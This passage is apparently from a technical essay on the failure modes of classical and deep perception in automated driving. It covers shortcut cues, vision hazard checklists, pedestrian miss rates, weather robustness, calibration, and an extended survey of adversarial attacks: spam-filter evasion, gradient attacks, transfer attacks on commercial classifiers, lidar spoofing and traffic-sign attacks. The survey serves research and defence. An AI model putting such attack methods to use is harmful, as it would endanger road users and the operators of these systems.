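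A high score can also be ambiguous for software that plans a route directly from camera images. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), Löwens, Funke and Condurache of Bosch replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The planner still received the car's own speed and acceleration, but it had no view of current traffic. It scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras. Removing the camera images lowered the score much more on another benchmark, Bench2Drive. The NAVSIM result shows that a high score on that benchmark does not prove that a planner responds to traffic. It does not show that ordinary planners ignore traffic, because Löwens and colleagues trained this one specifically to use the stored information.

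*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary planner by removing the objects it had detected and measuring how much its planned path changed. On average, objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as those that could not. But in some frames, an irrelevant object changed the path as much as a relevant one.

### Learned cues and written cues

Shortcuts are specific to learning from data, because they come from learning correlations, which both classical and deep classifiers do. A hand-written rule can't come to rely on a copyright tag by accident, because an engineer would have to decide that a tag means a horse. A rule can still use a poor substitute for the object, such as movement in the Carnegie Mellon lidar software, but that choice is visible in the formula.

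Greater network depth can reduce the problem if the network learns to recognise the object well enough that the shortcut adds little. It can also hide the problem, because the network may score well while relying on cues that nobody has thought to test.

The same basic tests work for both kinds of classifier. Engineers can remove a suspected cue, add it to an image of something else, or change the background, and they need only the classifier's output. In experiments by Zlotnikov and colleagues, varying the relation between objects and backgrounds during training also helped, on both the original and the altered images. But engineers can test for a particular cue only if they already suspect it, and PASCAL VOC had been a popular benchmark for years before researchers noticed the tag in the heatmaps.

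## Weather, blur and glare in older and newer vision algorithms

Engineers are unlikely to test for glare, fog or a copyright tag unless someone thinks of it first. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies an established method of safety analysis to computer vision to find difficult conditions systematically. Its checklist of more than 900 hazards covers vision algorithms in general, so it applies to hand-written rules as well as to deep networks.

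### From guide words to hazards

In a hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, engineers divide a system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than", and ask what each combination could mean and what harm could result. For a pipe in a chemical plant, combining "more" with "pressure" might lead them to consider a burst.

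Zendel and colleagues treat vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as air and meets objects before it reaches a camera, and an algorithm then processes the image. They count anything that causes a loss of information along the way as a hazard. They divide the process into seven parts, because they split the camera into optics and electronics and consider single objects separately from relations between objects.

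The seven parts have 52 parameters, and pairing each parameter with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Some combinations made no sense, and others had several meanings. The final list has 947 entries and took nine experts a year to produce, according to a short article by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in *ERCIM News*.

One entry combines the object's texture with the guide word "no". The meaning is that the object has no texture, and the consequence is that it looks uniform. The hazard is that software cannot find reliable correspondences, which matters for stereo vision. Stereo software looks for the same patch of the scene in the images from two cameras and measures how far the patch has shifted sideways:

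distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a shift of 20 pixels means the object is 25 metres away, and a shift of 25 pixels means it is 20 metres away. On a blank wall, the patches at both shifts look the same, so the software may choose the wrong distance.

Another entry combines "More" with the intensity of a light source, which results in overexposure. Other entries cover objects with both shiny and dull surfaces, which produce glare, and regularly spaced objects, which the software may confuse with one another.

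Six of the seven parts come before the algorithm. If overexposure has turned a pedestrian's outline white, neither a hand-written rule nor a deep network can recover it from that image. The two kinds of algorithm may still differ in how well they use the remaining information.

### Difficult regions and missing test cases

Six experts reviewed the list of hazards and judged 289 entries relevant to stereo vision. They looked for these hazards in three standard test sets. The 2006 edition of Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes, contained 34 (12%), the 2014 edition contained 57 (20%), and the road scenes of KITTI contained 76 (26%). Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three. An algorithm could therefore score well on these benchmarks without being tested on most of the known hazards.

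Zendel and colleagues outlined the hazardous regions they had found and ran six stereo algorithms on the images. None of the six learned from labelled examples, so they count as rule-based perception. A pixel counted as wrong if the algorithm's estimate of its shift was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no estimate. The error rate in the hazardous regions was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for whole images, averaging about 1.6 across algorithms and datasets. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as whole images, so the small size of the regions does not explain the difference.

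The KITTI results are less reliable because their reference measurements came from a laser scanner, which many of the hazards also affect. The scanner often got no measurement from reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials. Only 37% of the pixels in KITTI's hazardous regions had a reference measurement, so the comparison may have left out some of the worst errors.

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger propose choosing the right 100 kilometres of test driving instead of driving a million. This is a reasonable way to test rare cases, since random driving mostly repeats common ones. But a checklist of hazards contains only those its experts thought of, and hazards can also occur together. The 289 stereo hazards form 41,616 possible pairs, such as glare on a surface with no texture, so a test set could cover every hazard separately but few of the pairs.

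*Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, a 2017 follow-up by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, surveyed 28 stereo datasets from two decades. It tested nine algorithms on some of them and found that images with hazards tended to be harder. It also listed test cases that were still missing. Poor coverage of rare cases was therefore a problem for hand-written algorithms before it appeared on Bosch's lists of concerns about deep learning.

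### What average scores left out

Pedestrian detection had a related problem. *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2012) tested 16 detectors, all built before deep learning dominated the field, on the Caltech benchmark. Most used features similar to HOG. The table shows the average miss rates of the best detector in each category and of the HOG detector.

| Pedestrians in the test | Best of 16 | HOG detector |
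|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 90% |
| "Reasonable": at least 50 pixels tall, at most 35% hidden | 51% | 68% |
| Near: at least 80 pixels tall, fully visible | 22% | 44% |
| Medium: 30 to 80 pixels tall, fully visible | 77% | 87% |
| Far: under 30 pixels tall | 95% | 97% |
| Partly hidden (up to 35%) | 73% | 84% |
| Heavily hidden (35% to 80%) | 93% | 96% |

Dollár and colleagues converted pedestrians' heights in pixels into the time a car takes to reach them. With their camera, a person 1.8 metres tall appears about 1,800 ÷ *d* pixels tall at a distance of *d* metres. Someone 80 pixels tall is 22.5 metres away, which a car at 55 km/h covers in 1.5 seconds. Someone 30 pixels tall is 60 metres away, which the same car covers in 4 seconds.

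The detectors did best on people who were so close that a warning might come too late. The medium range matters most for driving and contained 69% of the labelled pedestrians. Even the best detector missed 77% of the pedestrians in that range. On INRIA's large and mostly clear photographs, the best detector missed only 20%.

The "reasonable" category later became the usual test, and *Hybrid Channel Based Pedestrian Detection* (2019) describes it as the standard in almost all research on pedestrian detection. By the same conversion, the category's minimum of 50 pixels excludes anyone more than 36 metres away, a distance a car travelling at 55 km/h covers in 2.4 seconds. A detector can therefore score very well on this test and still miss most people in the range where a driver or a braking system has time to react.

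An even earlier measure, which scored detectors on separate image windows, was less realistic. Researchers switched to scoring on whole images in 2009 because the window method had proved flawed, according to *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection* (Benenson, Omran and colleagues, 2014).

Stereo researchers also recognised that averages can hide errors. A thin lamp post, for example, covers so few pixels that missing it hardly changes an average. In *The HCI Stereo Metrics*, Honauer, Maier-Hein and Kondermann (2015) proposed nine separate measures for features such as flat surfaces, fine structures and sudden changes in depth, because not all pixels are equally important or equally difficult.

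The Bosch engineers' complaint that the usual metrics ignore safety therefore applies equally to older perception algorithms, and they were right in 2024 to treat it as a concern for any driving component. But Dollár and colleagues tested single images, and they note that a complete system can do better by tracking people over time or adding other sensors.

Deep detectors reduced these failures unevenly. On Caltech, the best older detectors missed 22% of near pedestrians and 77% of those at medium range. The detector in *Part-Level Convolutional Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2018) missed 6.0% and 53.7%. The gap between the two ranges narrowed from 55 percentage points to 48, but the medium-range miss rate went from 3.5 times the near rate to almost 9 times. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, the drop in the medium-range miss rate matters more than either comparison.

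*Too Far to See?* (2017) introduced a deep detector for distant pedestrians. The detector missed 41.9% of them on Caltech, while the next best deep detectors missed 60.5% and 62.6%. The paper's "far" group makes up most of the pedestrians on Caltech, so it must include many whom Dollár and colleagues would place in the medium range. The improvement suggests that earlier detectors missed some of these people because of their design, not only because the images contained too little information.

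### Deep networks in blur, fog and darkness

*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an early study of degraded images in deep learning, found that several image classifiers were very sensitive to blur and noise but surprisingly resilient to compression and changes in contrast. VGG16, one of the deeper networks tested, seemed more robust than the others. The paper suggests that depth may help a network learn features that noise does not affect.

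Researchers then built standard tests for this. As Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on photographs corrupted by software. Michaelis and colleagues created a similar benchmark for object detection and also found large drops in performance.

More recent detectors still have this weakness. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested three recent YOLO detectors and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on increasingly corrupted everyday photographs. All four got steadily worse in much the same way. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance images, the accuracy of another transformer-based detector fell to about a third under the most severe noise, motion blur or artificial snow.

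Mahin and colleagues used images of real bad weather instead of computer-generated effects. They trained five deep detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on images from ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Scores fell by up to 62.9% at night. DETR, the least robust of the five, kept an average of 69% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

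The paper attributes the losses solely to the change in conditions, but its experiment also changed the dataset. The clear test images came from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, so some of the loss might have occurred on any unfamiliar dataset. A fairer baseline would be clear daytime images from the same cameras and streets as the bad-weather ones.

Their finding that buses were the most sensitive class also rests on few examples, since the test images contained only 23 buses in fog and 57 at night. And they used a single random seed throughout. D'Amour and colleagues had found that networks differing only in their seed varied much more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, so some of the differences between the five detectors may be due to chance.

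Large pretrained models have not removed the problem either. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models that answer questions about images. They added artificial glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches like dirt on a lens to the images. One of the tests, NuScenes-QA-mini, consists of questions about the objects around a car, such as how many there are and what they are doing.

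| Model | Clean images | With glare | With fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% |

DriveFusionQA had the lowest accuracy on clean images and lost none of it under glare or fog. Alpamayo lost about five percentage points under glare but still gave the most correct answers. Someone choosing a model by its relative loss would pick DriveFusionQA, although Alpamayo was more accurate in all three conditions.

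A stable score can also mean that a model makes little use of the image. On questions from French driving theory tests, glare made almost no difference to the accuracy of any of the five models, and Qwen's rose slightly, from 55.8% to 56.4%. The questions also test driving knowledge, and each offers only two to four answers, so a model may be able to answer some without a clear view of the road. Mammen and colleagues conclude that the models still make some use of degraded images, but caution that stable accuracy does not prove that a model's reasoning relies on the image.

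### Older and newer methods on the same images

None of these experiments with deep networks included an older method. To find out whether deep learning made the problem worse, researchers have to test both kinds of method on the same degraded images. Such comparisons seem scarce. Two come close, but neither tests a HOG pedestrian detector against a current deep one.

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers on 14 types of traffic sign. Some used HOG features with a support vector machine or a simpler classifier, others used the raw pixels, and one was a small neural network with two convolutional layers and two further layers. They trained each classifier on 7,292 clear images and tested it on 200,040 degraded ones, covering 12 kinds of degradation at five levels of severity.

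Severe blur or overexposure reduced every method's accuracy by at least 27%. Video compression errors, which can shift parts of a sign out of place, reduced it by at least 46% at the highest level. In severe snow, all the methods had similar accuracy, perhaps because the snow hid so much of the sign.

The designs differed more clearly in haze. As the haze thickened, the network's accuracy stayed fairly constant, while that of the HOG classifiers fell steadily. Temel and colleagues suggest that the network did better because it learns spatial patterns directly from the images. But it has so few layers that its results are weak evidence about the much deeper networks in modern cars.

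Some hand-designed methods did better in the second comparison. In *UnrealStereo*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2016) used a video game engine to make surfaces gradually shinier, more transparent or less textured while keeping the rest of the scene the same. They tested three hand-designed stereo algorithms and two that use neural networks. They also marked shiny regions, such as windscreens, in real road images from KITTI. The table gives the percentage of pixels for which the estimated shift between the left and right images was wrong by more than three pixels.

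| Algorithm | Design | KITTI, whole images | KITTI, shiny regions | Shiny ÷ whole | Very shiny virtual screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAS | Hand-designed | 9.3% | 35.9% | 3.9 | 64.5% |
| SPS-St | Hand-designed | 5.1% | 23.0% | 4.5 | 28.5% |
| CoR | Hand-designed | 4.9% | 23.4% | 4.8 | 27.6% |
| MC-CNN | Network compares patches | 4.5% | 21.2% | 4.7 | 59.6% |
| DispNetC | Network throughout | 10.7% | 36.8% | 3.4 | 81.5% |

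On the virtual television screen, the best hand-designed algorithms had about half as many wrong pixels as MC-CNN and a third as many as DispNetC. But in shiny regions of real road scenes, MC-CNN did slightly better than all three hand-designed algorithms. The networks may have done badly on the screen partly because they were trained on very different images, MC-CNN on KITTI's road scenes and DispNetC on synthetic images of flying objects. MC-CNN's road results may also be too favourable, because the test used KITTI's public training images and the network may have been trained on some of them.

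Relative loss can mislead, as DispNetC's results show. Its error rate in shiny regions was 3.4 times its overall rate, the smallest increase of the five, but only because it already made so many errors elsewhere. It had the highest error rate both overall and in shiny regions. A safety engineer needs the absolute figure to estimate how often the car will misjudge a distance. The relative figure is more useful for judging how far a good score on ordinary images overstates performance in difficult ones.

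Weather, blur and glare also affect hand-written stereo algorithms and HOG classifiers, so on this evidence sensitivity to them is not specific to deep learning. It is less clear whether deep networks are more or less sensitive than older methods, because the direct comparisons have conflicting results and involve small or early networks.

Some remedies work for both older and newer methods. Temel and colleagues adjusted the brightness and contrast of every image before classifying it, much as Dalal and Triggs had normalised contrast within the HOG detector. After this adjustment, darkening the signs lowered each method's accuracy by only a few percent. Adding simulated images of signs in bad conditions to the training set raised the network's average accuracy by 2.2%, but raised that of the two HOG classifiers by only 0.2% and 1.8%.

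In stereo vision, a common remedy is to use more of the surrounding image. The two most robust hand-designed algorithms combined evidence over larger regions, which helped them with shiny and transparent surfaces. DispNetC also uses a wide area of the image. On low-texture surfaces in Middlebury's real indoor scenes, it got 31.8% of pixels wrong, compared with 58% to 67% for the hand-designed algorithms.

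## Deliberate small perturbations: linear classifiers and deep networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. Fog and glare affect an image in the same way whatever software reads it, but an attacker can study a particular classifier and choose the change that harms it most. Spammers were doing much the same to linear classifiers about ten years before the best-known adversarial examples appeared. Those examples are photographs that look normal to people but fool a deep network, which is why the problem is often associated with deep learning.

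### From spam to photographs

A linear spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and blocks the email if the total is too high. In 2004, *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, pointed out that almost all such methods assumed that nobody would change the data in response. A filter could therefore get worse quickly once spammers learned to defeat it.

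*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers misspelled words that counted against them and added words common in legitimate email. By starting with the words that had the largest weights, they could get a message past the filter with few changes and keep it readable. They used the same tricks against hand-written filter rules. One early remedy was to spread the weights more evenly, so that a spammer had to change more words.

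Some researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to be safer. In 2013, the developers of a detector for malicious PDF files attacked their own nonlinear support vector machine, and their strongest attack worked on only 0.025% of the files. But Biggio and Roli point out that this attack was suited to linear classifiers.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input alters the score fastest. They tested it on classifiers that counted about 100 keywords in a PDF file. An attacker can easily add keywords to such a file, but removing them may break it. A linear support vector machine almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers without a copy of the classifier could train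 a substitute on 100 files, using the target's answers as labels, and attacks designed for the substitute worked almost as often.

Small neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their scores hardly changed far from the decision boundary, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the attack towards files that resembled legitimate ones, it succeeded much more often. A classifier that resists one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

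In the same paper, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7. The result was an early adversarial image, and it only weakly resembled a 7.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the problem in deep networks. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers were trying to understand what networks learn, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected to see changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. In one set of altered photographs, the deep network AlexNet classified every object as an ostrich.

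Szegedy and colleagues also tested linear classifiers on handwritten digits. The table shows the average distortion needed to make each classifier get all its training images wrong. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small during training.

| Classifier | Error on unaltered test images | Distortion needed |
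|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Network built on an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The most accurate linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the two ordinary networks. Strong weight decay made a linear classifier harder to fool, but also much less accurate. Random noise caused far fewer errors than the deliberate perturbations, even when it was about five times as large. With noise at a distortion of 0.3, the most accurate linear classifier got 15.6% of the images wrong and the two ordinary networks about 5%.

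Biggio and Roli therefore object to accounts that date the field from 2014, when the work on deep networks became widely known. They also disagree that an adversarial example should involve the smallest possible change, since a real attacker would rather make a larger change that fools the classifier reliably. They recommend increasing the permitted change step by step and measuring how quickly accuracy falls.

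### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that starts with linear classifiers. Such a classifier computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x values are the inputs, such as pixels, and the w values are their weights. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. The score then rises by

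ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

To lower the score, the attacker does the opposite. Each change is tiny, but they all push the score in the same direction, so their combined effect grows with the number of inputs.

For example, imagine a linear classifier that reads the 8,192 pixels of a 64 by 128 window directly, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may change each pixel by one of the 255 steps between black and white. The largest possible shift is

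8,192 × 0.05 × 1/255 ≈ 1.6

A support vector machine is trained to score people at least 1 and background at most −1. A shift of 1.6 could lower a person's score from 1 to −0.6, and the classifier would then report background, even though nobody would notice a change of one brightness step.

If each pixel instead goes up or down by one step at random, most of the effects cancel out. The typical shift is

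√8,192 × 0.05 × 1/255 ≈ 0.018

The deliberate change is about 90 times as effective as random noise, and this factor is the square root of the number of pixels. A classifier can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still be easy to fool with a deliberate change.

The ratio is smaller if the weights are unequal. In general, it equals the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, so a classifier that relied on a single pixel would have a ratio of 1. The spam filter remedy could therefore backfire with images. Evenly spread weights hinder someone who can change only a few words, but for a given sum of squared weights, they give the greatest advantage to someone who can change every pixel slightly.

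Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. It misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s. After they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits.

They argue that deep networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which makes them easier to train. Their attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. On all ten digits, with the same permitted change, the attack produced an error rate of 89.4% for a neural network and 99.9% for a linear classifier. In a demonstration with a photograph, changing each pixel by about one brightness step fooled the deep network GoogLeNet.

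Networks with hidden layers have a remedy that linear classifiers lack. Goodfellow and colleagues included adversarial examples in the training of a larger network of the same kind, and its error rate on such examples fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or higher. A linear classifier can't learn to ignore small changes around each training image while giving different images different answers, but a network with a hidden layer can in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call the criticism of deep networks as vulnerable to adversarial examples "somewhat misguided". Still, 17.9% is far above the network's error rate of about 0.8% on unaltered digits.

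### Limits of the linear explanation

Deep networks are less linear than this explanation assumes. Many divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many of these regions. Lines in the direction of the attack also crossed more regions than lines in random directions.

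The large gap between deliberate and random changes may not require the whole function to be linear. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis of linear classifiers to classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and reports that modern deep networks meet this condition. The boundary can be nearly flat even if the network's score changes unevenly on the way to it.

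In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) attribute vulnerability to small perturbations to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. In their example, each picture contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the vertical pictures are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can't recognise the line's direction, but it can classify every picture correctly by adding up the brightness, so a barely visible change in brightness can reverse its answer. A quadratic classifier can recognise the direction because it can multiply pairs of pixels. In pictures of four pixels, fooling it takes a change about seven times as large (0.71 compared with 0.1), which visibly alters the line.

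They also proved a limit for linear classifiers. If two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no mistakes, then

average change needed to fool it ≤ ½ × distance between the two classes' average images

Better training can't overcome this limit. It is a serious problem for varied objects, because the average of many different images is mostly a blur, and two blurs can be very similar.

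Experiments with support vector machines gave mixed evidence on whether flexibility helps. The table shows the average size of the change Fawzi and colleagues needed to fool each classifier, with every image scaled to a length of 1.

| Support vector machine | 4s and 5s: test error | 4s and 5s: change needed | Aeroplanes and cars: test error | Aeroplanes and cars: change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
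| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Most flexible (narrow RBF kernel) | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On digits, fooling the most flexible classifier took a change four times as large as fooling the linear one. On photographs, which are closer to what a car's camera records, flexibility made little difference and all the classifiers were easy to fool. For comparison, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

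Fawzi and colleagues then compared small neural networks with similar accuracy. Networks with two layers were clearly harder to fool than those with one, but a third layer added little. Two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were about equally easy to fool. This is evidence that depth is not the cause of the weakness, though none of the networks was really robust.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to the data, arguing that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the right answer. Training rewards a classifier for using any helpful pattern, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones without visibly changing the image.

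To test this, they slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network would put it in a different class. They then labelled each image with that wrong class. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for instance. But when the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these images got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on the test images. The new network still got 43.7% right.

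Unlike the copyright tag in the horse photographs, which has no reliable link to horses, these faint patterns remain useful for classifying new images of the same kind. Collecting more varied data may therefore remove cues like the tag but leave the patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability does not come from a particular type of model. They tested only neural networks, so their conclusion is a prediction for classical learned perception. They also accept that there may be other causes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) recounts that researchers have been trying to explain adversarial examples for more than a decade. But the proposed causes of linearity, lack of flexibility and faint patterns in the data would all affect older classifiers too.

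### Attacks that work on several classifiers

An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested this on handwritten digits with five types of classifier: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training images) and a deep network.

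Images altered to fool logistic regression also fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. The decision tree was the most vulnerable classifier, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which classifier the attack targeted. The deep network was the least vulnerable, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. A majority vote among all five classifiers was wrong up to 44.14% of the time, so combining them gave only limited protection.

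Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar difference. Images altered to fool their most accurate linear classifier fooled the network with two layers of 100 units 2% of the time, while images altered to fool that network fooled the linear classifier 28.9% of the time.

These results do not show that deep networks are safe, because an attacker who targets a network directly can do much better. The changes were also large. Several of Papernot and colleagues' attacks changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Their attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the others, so its success rates aren't comparable. But the results show that replacing a deep network with an older trained classifier would not remove the problem.

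Keeping a classifier's workings secret offers little protection either. Papernot and colleagues attacked commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google without knowing how the services worked. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression model on the answers, and altered images to fool that model. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's 88.94%.

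### Can small changes fool a HOG detector?

A HOG detector combines a linear classifier with hand-designed features. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) tested classifiers that use HOG features on images altered to fool neural networks, and found that the features gave no defence, even against the simple attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The paper also cites earlier work in which direct attacks succeeded against HOG classifiers for medical images.

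The change probably has to be larger or more visible than for a deep network in some parts of the image but not in others. HOG features record differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Along a clear outline, the difference might be 100 brightness steps. Changing each pixel by one step then turns the measured direction of the edge by only about one degree, and each direction bin is at least 20 degrees wide. A strong outline is therefore difficult to erase with invisible changes.

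On a plain road surface, where neighbouring pixel values differ by only one or two, the same change can create an edge or reverse the direction of an existing one. The contrast normalisation that helps the detector in poor light then strengthens these faint edges. A HOG detector may therefore be easier to fool in the plain parts of an image. Researchers could test this by attacking a HOG detector and a deep detector on the same pedestrian images, gradually increasing the permitted change.

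### Hand-written rules and false laser echoes

The linear mechanism does not apply in the same way to the Carnegie Mellon lidar software, because its formula combines only four scores and lacks the thousands of weights through which tiny changes could add up. If an attacker raised each score by 1%, the result would rise by about 3%, which matters only for an object already close to the threshold.

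The software has other weaknesses. It groups laser points by distance, so one extra point in a gap could join two objects. Its formula also does not check whether an object is physically possible.

Learned lidar detectors have a similar gap. Researchers have made lidar record false points by sending it false laser echoes. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) first tried this without tailoring the echoes to the detector in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. It varied the position and pattern of the false points, but the detector reported no false obstacles.

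*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) then identified a general weakness in learned detectors and used it in a successful attack. A real car blocks lidar from measuring its interior and whatever is behind it. The detectors did not account for either limit, and accepted a sparse set of points in the shape of a car as a solid car.

As one remedy, *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) uses a written rule about physics to check whether each detected object casts the expected shadow, an empty region behind it that the laser can't reach. The check works with any detector, so it could also have protected the Carnegie Mellon software.

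Published attacks on lidar seem to concentrate on learned detectors, so it is unclear whether rule-based ones are easier to fool. The drinks can and the dummy car showed that rule-based radar can be deceived, but both were physical objects that a bystander could see. Sensitivity to many tiny coordinated changes is therefore specific to learning from data. ISO/IEC's report attributes such weaknesses to complex AI models, but simpler trained classifiers are also sensitive to these changes.

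### Altered signs and commercial cars

An attacker on the road usually can't edit the pixels in a car's camera images, so the alteration has to be on the object itself and work from different distances and angles. Detectors also have to find an object before they classify it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported the first adversarial examples against detectors, but found that predicting bounding boxes seemed to provide some natural defence.

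*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. Earlier studies had mostly tested research models. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier studies had suggested.

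One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work throughout the car's approach. Suppose the camera has 30 chances to detect the sign and the attack hides it 95% of the time, independently each time. The sign then stays hidden throughout in 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of cases. The true figure would probably be higher, because real frames resemble one another and an attack that works on one is likely to work on others.

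Memory can have the opposite effect on a fake sign. If the system remembers a sign after one detection, an attack that works only 5% of the time would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Requiring several detections before accepting a sign would reduce this risk, but the car would also take longer to recognise real signs.

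## Unreliable confidence scores

If a detector has low confidence that it has found a pedestrian, the car can slow down or give more weight to another sensor. This would help in fog, near an altered sign or behind an unfamiliar vehicle only if the detector's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers were already correcting the scores of support vector machines in the 1990s, although Abrecht and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty with confidence to deep networks.

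### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 detections with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident one is right more often.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

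ECE = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a detector reports 100 people. For 60 of them, its confidence averages 90%, but only 48 (80%) are real. For the other 40, its confidence averages 60%, and 26 (65%) are real. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a confidence score useful. If half the windows in a test contain a person, a classifier that gives every window a score of 50% has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish the windows that contain a person from those that don't.

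Low-confidence detections can also hide overconfidence in the others, because the expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all detections. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that object detectors produce many candidates with confidence close to zero. If a detector produces 900 candidates at 1% confidence, of which 9 are real, and 100 at 80%, of which 60 are real, its ECE is only 2%, although the detections most likely to make the car brake are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

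ECE also leaves out everyone the detector missed, because a missed person has no confidence score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no explicit uncertainty for the areas outside their detections. Planning software therefore can't estimate how risky it is to drive through an apparent gap.

### Correcting the scores of older classifiers

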